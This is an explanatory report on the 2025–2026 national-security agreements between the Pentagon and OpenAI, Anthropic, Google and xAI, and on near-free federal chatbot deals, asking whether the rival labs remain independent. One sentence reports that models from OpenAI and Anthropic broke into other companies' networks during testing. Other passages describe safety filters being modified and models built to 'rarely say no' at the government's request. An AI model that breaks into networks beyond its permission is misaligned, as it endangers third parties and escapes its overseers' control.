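# Frontier AI labs' parallel national-security contracts with the US government

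## The labs, the government as buyer, and what independence means

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States the main ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; and xAI, which makes Grok and is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) named these four competitors together as suppliers, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). The news site The Intercept later sued for the contract documents and reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that each agreement was worth up to $200 million and that the four shared whole passages of wording.

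If four or more competing labs serve the same government on similar terms, are they still several independent AI projects, or effectively one? The answer matters because each independent project is a separate place where somebody can turn down a request.

The labs have three kinds of ties to the government. Defense agreements are contracts with the Pentagon, at first to build prototypes and later to run models on its classified networks. Civilian access deals give other federal agencies the same products cheaply or almost free through OneGov, the program in which the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates software deals for the whole government. The first of those offers are now expiring, and GSA has replaced OpenAI's with discounted usage-based pricing. The third tie is political. The administration has backed construction of the data centers the labs need, and a company would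 not want to lose that support, even though it isn't part of any defense contract. Defense and civilian work sometimes overlap. For instance, OpenAI has its models at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the national laboratories that look after the country's nuclear weapons.

### Reading the contracts

A contract's ceiling, the most the government may spend, is a poor guide to how much a lab needs the government. News reports of these deals usually lead with the ceiling, but it can be far larger than the money obligated, which is the amount the government has legally committed. When OpenAI won its agreement in June 2025, the value was $200,000,000 and the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998, or about 1 percent, according to the award notice as reproduced by HigherGov, a contracts database. The deal was an "other transaction agreement", a form exempt from many ordinary procurement rules.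 Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out that the whole project was due to finish by July 2026, whereas many of the Pentagon's other big technology awards spread their headline sums over years.

A usage restriction is a limit that the developer sets on what a customer may do with its model. The developer can write it into the contract or train the model to decline certain requests. A contract clause only works if someone notices a breach and is willing to enforce the clause. A trained refusal works without monitoring, but it disappears if the customer gets the developer to train it out. Contractual restrictions looked routine in 2025. TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* reports that OpenAI said its first Pentagon contract required the department to follow the company's usage policies.

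The "all lawful uses" term reverses that by letting the government use a model for anything the law permits, whatever the developer's own policy says. Other common wordings are "any lawful purpose" and "lawful operational use." Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, defended the term to senators by saying that accepting a developer's limits would be like "Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at," as Financial Express reported in *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*. The argument against the term is that the law permits a good deal. Legal experts told Nolan, for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), that agencies may lawfully buy personal data from commercial brokers and run AI over it, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance of Americans. Limiting the government to lawful uses therefore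 gives little assurance to a developer that wants no part in mass surveillance.

The Pentagon keeps its secrets on classified networks. The relevant ones are Impact Level 6, which *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* says holds data up to "secret", one step below top secret, and Impact Level 7, which holds more sensitive material. This matters for usage restrictions because outsiders, including most of the developer's own staff, cannot see into these networks. In April 2026, hundreds of Google employees warned their chief executive in a letter that harmful uses might occur without their knowledge, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used his company's tools in a particular airstrike on Iran, he said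 he did not know, according to The Intercept.

### Three arrangements that look alike on paper

In the loosest arrangement, the labs are rival suppliers to one customer. Large buyers write their own contract forms, so similar contracts don't imply that the suppliers have merged. The Pentagon's chatbot portal, GenAI.mil, looks like this kind of arrangement. Google's Gemini was there first, and Grok and ChatGPT joined it on August 31, 2026, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026), so the three now compete for the same users. More than 1.3 million defense personnel had tried the portal by May, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. In the same announcement, the Pentagon said it wanted many suppliers so that it could avoid "vendor lock", or dependence on one of them.

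A state-centered bloc is a set of formally separate firms, each tied so closely to one government that it can direct them all in the same way. The firms don't buy one another. They still compete for customers and staff, and their chief executives may loathe each other. But on the questions the government cares about, every firm gives the same answer, because giving a different one would do it too much harm.

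A single merged project would go much further, putting a common pool of researchers, chips and model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) under one chain of command. Such a project is usually compared to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Nothing public about the labs' agreements comes close to this. OpenAI and SpaceX have had trouble sharing even a coding tool. In August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would withdraw its models from Cursor, a tool that SpaceX had bought, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. OpenAI reversed its decision in December only after negotiating stronger protections, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

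The labs could be rival suppliers or a bloc, and either arrangement would produce similar paperwork. A better test is what happens when a lab refuses an order. An ordinary supplier loses that order and the buyer goes elsewhere, while a lab in a bloc loses far more than the order was worth and the other firms take note. Anthropic's exclusion from defense work in 2026 has features of both. The Pentagon planned to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), and it also barred its contractors from using them.

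More competition among the labs could leave each of them with less room to refuse the Pentagon. A buyer has to live with the conditions of a sole supplier, but if it has eight, it can drop whichever is the most awkward. Each new competitor that the Pentagon brings in therefore weakens the bargaining position of the rest.

### Five tests of independence

A lab can be largely independent in one respect and barely independent in another. Its independence depends on whether it can refuse a use, whether it can set its own terms, whether it could survive losing the government's business, whether it draws on its own capital and computing power, and whether it competes with the other labs instead of coordinating with them.

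A lab can refuse a use through a contract clause, through a model that declines the task, or by ending the service. Google's 2026 agreement for classified work seems to leave it very little power to refuse in the first two ways. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote publicly that Google "affirms it can't veto usage" and agrees to modify its safety filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, gave Nolan the same reading of the contract. The agreement says the technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but the experts Nolan consulted found nothing in that wording that binds the Pentagon. OpenAI claims much more power to refuse. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*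 (2026), OpenAI said in July 2026 that its contracts do not allow use for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions.

If labs can set their own terms, their contracts should differ. The Los Angeles Times reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called guardrails "negotiable" and said the companies "have different views" on them, but added that any guardrails must fit the government's own values and restrictions. The contrast between Google's and OpenAI's contracts suggests that he is at least partly right and that labs have some room to bargain within limits the government sets, though how much is hard to tell. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published a smaller portion of its contract than is known of Google's, so unpublished clauses might undo the guarantees in the published ones.

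Whether a lab survives losing a government contract depends less on the contract itself than on the other business it loses as a result. A lab that loses a $200 million agreement loses at most $200 million from the agreement itself, but it can lose far more if its other customers are defense contractors who must now drop its products. Anthropic estimates that its own exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in missed business, though no court has endorsed that estimate. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, so a lab of that size can evidently find investors while shut out of defense work. This is weak evidence about smaller firms such as Reflection AI, which had not yet released a model when it signed up for classified work in May 2026.

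The test of capital and computing power involves companies that are not labs in the narrow sense. Hays noted in *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies* (2024) that OpenAI's largest investor was Microsoft and Anthropic's was Amazon, and that Amazon was perhaps the Pentagon's largest supplier of cloud computing. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* describes how Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also provide the secure environments in which the labs' models run for the military. A lab may therefore depend on the government indirectly, through a cloud provider with far more government business to lose than the lab has. Google has its own cloud and doesn't depend on another provider in this way, but it has government cloud contracts to protect.

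The labs are rivals. Musk sued OpenAI for $150 billion and lost, because a jury found that he had sued too late. But on December 3, 2026, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX met with Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and the administration to implement a White House accord on AI safety, and all six companies accepted the same deadlines. They are to hire an external auditor by December 31 and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027, CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Many industries agree on safety standards and still compete fiercely on everything else, so shared audit deadlines are weak evidence of a bloc. Shared positions on which uses to refuse would be much stronger evidence.

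The tests can also conflict. Nolan observed that part of Google's answer to its protesting staff is that other companies have also accepted the "any lawful purpose" wording, and that holding out could expose it to legal and business risks. Competition helps the government get its terms here, because each lab can see that a rival will take the contract it turns down.

### How the labs came to defense work

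Google was the first of the four to face the choice, and in 2018 it decided to leave. It had signed a contract for Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyze drone footage, in September 2017. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest, and at least a dozen resigned. In June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google seemingly lost little besides that contract, since the same division was still pursuing a multibillion-dollar Pentagon cloud deal.

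Google published its AI principles that month. In them, it pledged not to build weapons, or surveillance tools "violating internationally accepted norms", but it also promised to keep working with the military in cybersecurity, training, recruitment and other areas. The pledge was therefore narrower than its reputation suggests.

OpenAI had a broader ban and loosened it sooner. Until January 10, 2024, its policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" outright. The rewritten policy still barred using the service to develop or use weapons but dropped the words "military and warfare", as The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). A spokesperson said the company wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who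 compared the two texts for The Intercept, thought the new one replaced a plain prohibition with "flexibility and compliance with the law". Two years later, the Pentagon asked every lab to make much the same change.

Partnerships followed in late 2024. On November 7, Anthropic joined the data company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to offer Claude to US defense and intelligence agencies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024). The offer included a Palantir system accredited at Impact Level 6. On December 4, OpenAI and the weapons maker Anduril announced joint work on drone defenses, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). By then, Meta had dropped its own ban on military uses of its Llama models.

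Google came last, on February 4, 2025, when it removed its pledges not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, as Fortune reported in *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). In *Responsible AI*, its account of the change, Google argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on AI that "supports national security". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave two further reasons in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025): capable models had become widely available, and "Western democratic values are under threat". He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons.

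These reversals came one at a time over thirteen months, under two presidents, and before the Pentagon had signed any of the 2025 prototype agreements, which suggests they were not the start of a bloc. In late 2024, Hays found more ordinary causes: models were expensive to build and investors wanted returns, defense work had become respectable in Silicon Valley, and layoffs had made employees less willing to protest. Companies under the same pressures can arrive at the same policy without anybody directing them. The reversals still affected later bargaining, because by mid-2025 neither Google nor OpenAI had a blanket public ban to cite when the Pentagon asked for more.

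## The four Pentagon prototype agreements of 2025

The Pentagon announced agreements with all four labs within four weeks. OpenAI's was announced on June 16, 2025, in the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). A day later, an official from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon office making the purchases, said more "frontier AI" partnerships were coming, according to DefenseScoop. On July 14, CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the same $200 million ceiling as OpenAI's. CDAO wanted the labs to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which software carries out a series of tasks instead of only answering questions.

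xAI was a late addition. The plan had first focused on more established companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had long-term deals with big cloud providers and relationships with the military. NBC News found no clear reason why officials added xAI after March. Grok had recently produced antisemitic posts, but the Pentagon said this was not enough to disqualify the company, since several frontier models had "produced questionable outputs". Musk had also just fallen out with President Trump, as DefenseScoop noted. In mid-2025, then, a lab evidently didn't need its owner to be on good terms with the president to get a contract.

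### How much the Pentagon committed

| Lab | Company named in the award notice | Agreement number | Announced | Committed at signing | End date listed by HigherGov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0012 | June 16, 2025 | $1,999,998 | June 15, 2027 |
| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0013 | July 14, 2025 | $1,999,998 | July 14, 2027 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | HQ0883-25-9-0014 | July 14, 2025 | $1,999,998 | July 14, 2027 |
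| xAI (apparently) | AIQ Phase LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0015 | July 14, 2025 | $1,999,998 | July 14, 2027 |

The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) does not name xAI. The third AI company it lists is AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco. xAI very likely signed through this company, because CDAO announced three new awards that day and xAI said it had won one of them, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025).

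The Pentagon committed about $8 million across the four agreements, which have a combined ceiling of $800 million. CDAO would have to exercise every option on all four to reach that ceiling, and Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* pointed out that this was not guaranteed. Anthropic called the $200 million a ceiling in its announcement, and so did Kelly (2025), a Google vice president, in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*.

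Public records show little additional money since then. HigherGov's entry for the OpenAI agreement, last modified on March 31, 2026, gives a total of $1,999,999, one dollar more than at signing, although by then the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year and added to the work. HigherGov's entries for the other three labs date from August 2025 and show only the original sums. The entries aren't fully reliable, since the one for OpenAI places the work in Las Vegas, whereas the Pentagon's notice places it mainly around Washington. The Pentagon may also be paying for newer work through other agreements. Public records therefore support the $8 million total, but the true figure could be higher.

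Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, found that Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, had agreed to pay OpenAI $3.5 million for training on its AI platform. This much less famous deal committed about 75 percent more money to OpenAI than CDAO had under its agreement, which had a headline value of $200 million. HigherGov lists the Cyber Command deal as fully funded from its start in October 2025.

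### How an other transaction agreement works

Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* notes that a prototype other transaction agreement is legally binding, though exempt from many procurement rules. The main exemption is from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary federal purchases. The Pentagon's authority to sign these agreements comes from section 4022 of title 10 of the US Code.

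The Pentagon first publishes a solicitation describing what it needs, and companies respond with proposals. The law calls for competition wherever practicable. HigherGov lists all four AI agreements as competed but gives the number of bidders as "not applicable", so outsiders can't tell whether any other company applied and lost.

A company then has to qualify, usually as a "nontraditional" defense contractor, which roughly means one that hasn't recently done defense work under the government's full cost-accounting rules. Other companies can generally still take part if they bring in a nontraditional partner or if at least a third of the cost comes from outside the federal government. Large companies can qualify too. HigherGov records significant nontraditional participation in all four agreements, including the one with Google, which it lists as a large business.

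Next, the two sides negotiate. An ordinary contract includes many mandatory clauses on matters such as accounting, subcontracting and intellectual property, but most of these are negotiable in an other transaction agreement. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes how several administrations have tried to draw developers of emerging technologies into defense work. Companies with no experience of defense accounting find other transaction agreements much easier to sign. If two of the labs' agreements share a clause, somebody probably chose to include it, whereas a clause shared by ordinary federal contracts is often required by regulation.

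The largest potential reward of a prototype agreement is the production contract that can follow it. If the Pentagon chose the company competitively and the company completes its prototype successfully, the Pentagon can award that contract without holding another competition. For example, in the same June 16, 2025 announcements that included the OpenAI notice, the Navy reported a sole-source contract with Booz Allen Hamilton, worth up to $96 million, for wireless networks for civilian mariners. The Navy justified the lack of competition by citing the exception for production that follows a prototype.

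A lab that did $2 million of prototype work could receive a far larger contract by the same route, without bidding for it. The four labs therefore have a considerable advantage over any AI company left out in 2025, but not over one another, because the Pentagon could make the same offer to whichever of the four it preferred.

Congress has limited visibility into these deals. The Pentagon can put up to $500 million into a single other transaction agreement without notifying Congress, according to Infobae's summary of a Wired investigation. The four ceilings total more than $500 million, but the limit applies to each agreement separately, and each is well below it.

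The public has an even harder time tracking these agreements. Poulson says other transaction agreements don't appear on USASpending.gov, the government's main spending website, because they fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. An older procurement database did list them, but in late February 2026 the government began redirecting its visitors to a newer site, where seeing Cyber Command's OpenAI contract requires a login. According to Infobae, procurement specialists warned that thin reporting makes it hard to establish what such agreements really cost or who is accountable for them, even when the products are meant for combat decisions.

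### The Tradewinds marketplace

CDAO also runs a faster route to Pentagon contracts, called Tradewinds. In the process Infobae describes, a company uploads a video of up to five minutes explaining how its AI product meets a need on a periodically updated government list. A panel reviews the videos at least once a month and admits those it selects to an online marketplace, which only people with a government or military email address can open. Each admitted product gets "post-competitive" status. Officials can then buy it without meeting many of the usual competition requirements, because the video review counts as the competition. A defense official told Wired that in several cases the Pentagon had then awarded a contract in less than a week.

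OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all take part in Tradewinds, but none of them has confirmed using it to win its 2025 agreement. CDAO said only that it had used its "organic acquisition authority", which apparently means its own power to sign contracts. HigherGov says the labs got the agreements through a "program solicitation", a label too general to show whether they used Tradewinds.

Contract awards through the marketplace totaled more than $3.26 billion by February 2026, according to the newsletter AI Weekly, as cited by Infobae. The list of needs changes with the politics of the day. Late in the Biden administration, the Pentagon asked for videos about products that promoted a culture of responsible AI and provided safety guardrails. In 2026, it asked for technology to make its forces more lethal and for AI agents to help select targets. A lab that wants to sell through the marketplace has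 to present its product as meeting a need on the current list.

### What the labs agreed to do

Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from The Intercept's Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. With help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the site obtained more than 400 pages of paperwork on the four agreements and their amendments, though the government had blacked out much of it. The Intercept reported that the companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" across the armed forces, and that the arrangement went well beyond selling software.

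All four agreements contain a two-way information-sharing clause. Each lab gives the Pentagon access to its best language models and feedback on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. It also briefs officials on how its models perform, how customers use or may soon use them, and how it expects the technology to develop. In return, the Pentagon may give the lab datasets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its own plans for future AI adoption.

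Under the contracts, one purpose of the mission briefings is "to inform development / release of technologies". If the clause works as intended, military needs could influence what a lab builds and when it releases a product. That would tie the labs to the Pentagon more closely than any sum of money in these agreements. But the clause only permits the Pentagon to share such information. The paperwork doesn't show how many briefings took place, or whether any lab changed a product because of one.

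All four labs also agreed that their engineers and policy experts would join Pentagon officials in tabletop exercises, where participants talk through how they would handle a realistic scenario. The labs were also to give presentations at technical meetings. The Pentagon hoped these exchanges would help refine the models for problems in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, and the same sentence to that effect appears in all four contracts.

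Another shared task is risk forecasting. The labs were to predict the dangers that their upcoming models and features might create, and to hold "threat ideation" exercises, in which people imagine how someone could use a technology to cause harm. The reason given in the contracts is that frontier labs have a clear view of what is coming next and can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". This makes some sense, since people outside a lab know little about its unreleased models.

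### Where the agreements differ, and what the redactions hide

The publicly visible differences between the agreements are small. Google was to brief the Pentagon, in classified and unclassified settings, on how US adversaries use AI, and to lead several seminars on deploying AI responsibly. The Intercept gives these as examples from Google's paperwork, so the other labs may have similar tasks.

The Pentagon seems to have asked the four labs for the same kind of relationship, but their public announcements describe rather different products. According to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*, OpenAI offered ChatGPT Gov and custom models for national security, and named cyber defense and health care for service members as uses. Anthropic offered its Claude Gov models, stressed reliability and interpretability (the study of how a model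 arrives at its answers), and planned to adjust its models using the Pentagon's data. Google offered its own AI chips, a platform for AI agents, and systems cut off from the internet that were already cleared for secret and top secret work. xAI launched a package called Grok for Government on the day of its award.

As the work went on, the Pentagon added deliverables (items a contractor must hand over), but the government redacted their descriptions on grounds of military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether all four labs took on the same extra work, or whether one agreed to something another turned down. The additions would reveal more about each lab's independence than the opening terms do, because every lab accepted the opening terms, and Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over later amendments.

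Usage restrictions are almost as unclear. The Intercept quoted none from the original agreements, although OpenAI said when it signed that every use had to comply with its policies. All four agreements may have included a similar term in 2025, or the labs may have relied on their standard policies without writing them into the contracts, which would have left them with less to enforce.

Some of the released documents may also be drafts. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the pages it received were marked as drafts. But according to its article *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a government lawyer confirmed that one OpenAI text, which called for models with "minimal refusal rates", was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation and later said it was not the final version. If the Pentagon released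 one draft by mistake, it may have released others. The clauses common to all four agreements are the safest to rely on, since the same mistake would have to occur four times. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which it disclosed in both articles.

### Close integration and conflicts of interest

Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge who studies the military use of machine learning, told The Intercept that the documents appeared to be the first to show how closely the labs and the Pentagon collaborate. She described engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. In her view, this casts doubt on the limits OpenAI and Anthropic say they place on military use, because both signed contracts that mention building autonomous systems long before they began to speak of firm red lines.

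Goodfriend is right that the labs' relationship with the Pentagon is unusually close. A software company doesn't normally advise a customer on strategy, attend its mission briefings and rehearse scenarios with its staff. Her point about red lines is weaker. "Autonomous systems" can mean weapons that choose their own targets, but it can also mean supply drones or software that defends a network. A lab could help with those and still refuse to let its model direct a weapon without human oversight. The contracts show that the labs agreed to work in the area their red lines cover, but whether they crossed those lines depends on the deliverables, which the government has redacted.

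Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the risk forecasting. She told The Intercept that a lab has a conflict of interest when it forecasts the risks of its own products, and that letting labs settle questions of life and death this way is a "subversion of democratic processes". She said the forecasts labs have published so far contain little evidence and dwell on risks that suit the labs, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to humanity's existence. She also asked whether the labs were fit to advise on guardrails, given that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' networks during testing. Khlaaf wants independent assessments instead.

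Competition among the Pentagon's four forecasters probably helps it compare their products, since a lab that plays down a danger in its own model risks being contradicted by a rival. A defender of the clause could make this argument, but it is much weaker where the labs' interests coincide. All four gain if the Pentagon believes that AI is advancing fast, that China is close behind, and that it should respond by buying more AI. Asking all four doesn't correct this shared bias, and may make it look like a consensus.

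The problem extends beyond these labs. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* finds that defense technology industry leaders have a growing role in setting policy on how the Pentagon acquires, tests and oversees technologies in which they have a financial stake. Still, Khlaaf's remedy is compatible with the contracts, because the Pentagon could hear the labs' forecasts, which draw on knowledge that no outsider has, and pay an independent reviewer to check them. Nothing The Intercept quoted from the four agreements provides for such a check.

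### Why the Pentagon wanted several suppliers

CDAO said in its announcement that the awards were mainly meant to broaden the department's experience with frontier AI and to help the companies understand what national security work requires. The office called its approach "commercial-first", meaning it would look to products already on the market before paying anyone to build something new. Breaking Defense traces the idea to reformers in Congress, who have long pressed the Pentagon to seek better and cheaper options outside the traditional defense industry, especially in information technology. The White House had also told agencies in April 2025 to make sure the government benefits from "a competitive American AI marketplace", The Express Tribune reported.

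Buying from four labs at once fits these aims well. Labs overtake one another every few months, so if the Pentagon had committed to one in July 2025, it could easily have had the second- or third-best model by Christmas. At about $2 million each, it could afford to try all four and postpone its choice. It also didn't have to accept a sole supplier's prices and conditions.

The labs had their own reasons to accept. OpenAI and xAI used their awards to launch business units for government customers, and a Pentagon contract is a useful reference when selling to other agencies. CDAO said in the same announcement that it was working with the General Services Administration to use the buying power of the whole government. Officials were thus encouraging the labs to compete while trying to pool agencies' purchases, which improves the government's negotiating position.

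### One buyer's template

The evidence strongly suggests that the four rivals' contracts have the same clauses because the Pentagon gave each company the same document, rather than because the companies agreed among themselves what to accept.

CDAO was the contracting office for all four agreements. It numbered them consecutively and committed exactly the same sum to each. In June it described OpenAI's work as addressing challenges "in both warfighting and enterprise domains". All three July notices refer to challenges "in across warfighting and enterprise domains", evidently because somebody replaced "both" with "across" and forgot to delete the "in". The Pentagon writes these notices itself, so the repeated error shows only that its staff copied and pasted their announcements. But the contracts also read as though the Pentagon drafted text once and reused it. Their shared passages describe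 "frontier AI companies" from the outside and explain how they can help the department, as a buyer would.

xAI's late arrival supports the same conclusion. Officials added it to a plan that they had designed around other companies, and its agreement still contains the shared clauses. The simplest explanation is that CDAO had a standard document ready. Given Musk's feud with OpenAI, it is also hard to imagine the two companies agreeing on a joint position.

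Some of the wording may nonetheless have come from a lab. The contracts describe frontier labs as having "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft", which sounds more like a sales pitch than a procurement officer's prose. OpenAI signed a month before the others, so CDAO could have reused passages from its proposal in the later contracts. In that case, OpenAI would have helped write its competitors' contracts without speaking to them. This is a guess that the public documents can't confirm.

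If the labs had coordinated, they might all have rejected the same clause or all have got the Pentagon to give up something of value. The unredacted text shows neither, and when the Pentagon asked for broader terms in 2026, Anthropic refused while the other three signed.

A template can still bring the labs closer to the state. Once four companies have signed similar agreements with one office, that office can propose the same amendment to all of them and see who objects. It also receives confidential forecasts from all four, while each lab knows only its own. As The Intercept describes it, the information-sharing clause connects each lab to the Pentagon but not to the other labs. The published passages don't show whether the companies attend the tabletop exercises together or separately. They would meet in a working group the Pentagon has since planned. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department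 of War* says that the department intends to bring together leaders from the frontier labs, the cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff, and that OpenAI will take part.

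## Near-free AI for federal agencies

Within three months of the Pentagon's July 2025 awards, GSA had arranged for federal agencies to use chatbots from all four labs for a dollar or less. Agencies order them through the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's catalog of suppliers whose prices and terms it has negotiated in advance. GSA added ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to the Schedule in early August, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. The near-free offers began within days.

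### The offers of August and September 2025

| Company and product | Announced | Price | Unit | Duration | Who was covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | August 6 | $1 | Agency | One year | Executive branch |
| Anthropic, Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | August 12 | $1 | Agency | Up to one year | All three branches |
| Google, Gemini for Government | August 21 | $0.47 | Agency | Through 2026 | Federal agencies |
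| Meta, Llama | September 22 | Free | None | None (the models are openly available) | All federal departments and agencies |
| xAI, Grok | September 25 | $0.42 | Agency | 18 months, to March 2027 | Federal agencies |

GSA (2025) priced ChatGPT at $1 per agency, not per user, and used the same unit for Claude six days later. A GSA spokesperson explained in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* that ChatGPT Enterprise had cost $191 per user per year on the Schedule. An agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000, and now it would pay $1 whether it had 1,000 users or 5,000. News reports disagree about the unit, probably because GSA's online portal, *OneGov IT*, later advertised ChatGPT at "$1 per user". Several trade publications have since given the same wrong unit for Claude.

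Google undercut OpenAI and Anthropic, and xAI then undercut Google. The labs were competing mainly for publicity, since the 58 cents between the highest and lowest prices was too little to affect an agency's choice of chatbot. GSA encouraged the competition by urging other American AI companies to "follow OpenAI's lead", and when xAI signed, GSA advertised the deal as the cheapest and longest so far.

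Meta gave up much less than the others because anyone can already download Llama for free. Meta's *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* (2025) describes an offer in which agencies' own technical teams run the models and keep full control of their data. The agencies still have to pay for the computers, but Meta has no way to start charging them by usage later.

### Why a lab would sell at a loss

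A dollar from a department with thousands of users can't cover the cost of answering their questions, so the labs must have expected to gain in some other way.

The simplest gain is adoption. GSA says roughly 3.5 million federal employees have access to AI through these deals, and people who learn one chatbot at work tend to keep using it. Usage across federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in the year to October 2026, according to Anthropic figures reported in MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. Anthropic also reported an eightfold rise in weekly users of Claude for Government since February, but that count may start from an unusually low point because President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude that month.

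Adoption also makes it harder for agencies to switch suppliers. Google's package let federal workers build their own AI agents, xAI assigned engineers to help agencies fit Grok into their work, and Anthropic offered similar technical support. An agency that switches has to retrain its staff and rebuild whatever they have built.

A lab would also rather get security approval early. Cloud services generally need authorization under FedRAMP, the federal program that vets cloud products, and the process is often lengthy. In 2025 the labs avoided the wait by selling through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, which already had approval. Agencies can also reuse one another's approvals, so a product becomes easier for other agencies to buy once one has approved it. *Buy SI*, GSA's current price list, recommends this reuse. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.)

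The labs could then charge for heavier use. xAI's deal let agencies upgrade to enterprise subscriptions with more features and higher limits, and OpenAI promised unlimited use of its advanced models for only 60 days. Software is commonly sold this way, and Microsoft offered its Copilot assistant free for the first year on the same portal. Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, also defended the offers as trials, saying agencies had wanted to try new technologies before committing to a long acquisition.

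### GenAI.mil

Google had months to make Gemini the default on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for general staff work, before Grok and ChatGPT arrived at the end of August 2026. The figure of 1.3 million users predates their arrival and counts everyone who had tried the portal, including people who never went back.

A portal with several models also makes it easier to change supplier, because the Pentagon can add or remove a model without sending its staff to a new website. GSA has built something similar for civilian agencies. Its internal chatbot, GSAi, gave staff a choice of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and GSA's chief AI officer hoped sharing it would help other agencies "make better buying decisions". GSA now sells agencies USAi, a suite for evaluating AI, for a platform fee plus usage costs.

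### What happened when the offers ran out

OpenAI's $1 deal ended in September 2026. Its replacement runs for 27 months from October 1 and gives agencies 50 percent off the price of tokens, the chunks of text, often parts of words, that labs use to measure usage. The new deal has no platform fee or minimum spend.

FedScoop's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* reports that Anthropic extended its dollar offer to October 31. On October 27, Anthropic agreed to a 40 percent discount on tokens, also with no minimum. The new deal covers all three federal branches and adds state, local, tribal and territorial governments. GSA's price list, updated on November 25, shows the deal lasting until January 2029.

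The other two labs still charge almost nothing. Gemini remains at $0.47 per agency, but the end date of Google's offer has moved from the end of 2026 to mid-November and then to February 2027. Grok costs $0.42 until March 2027.

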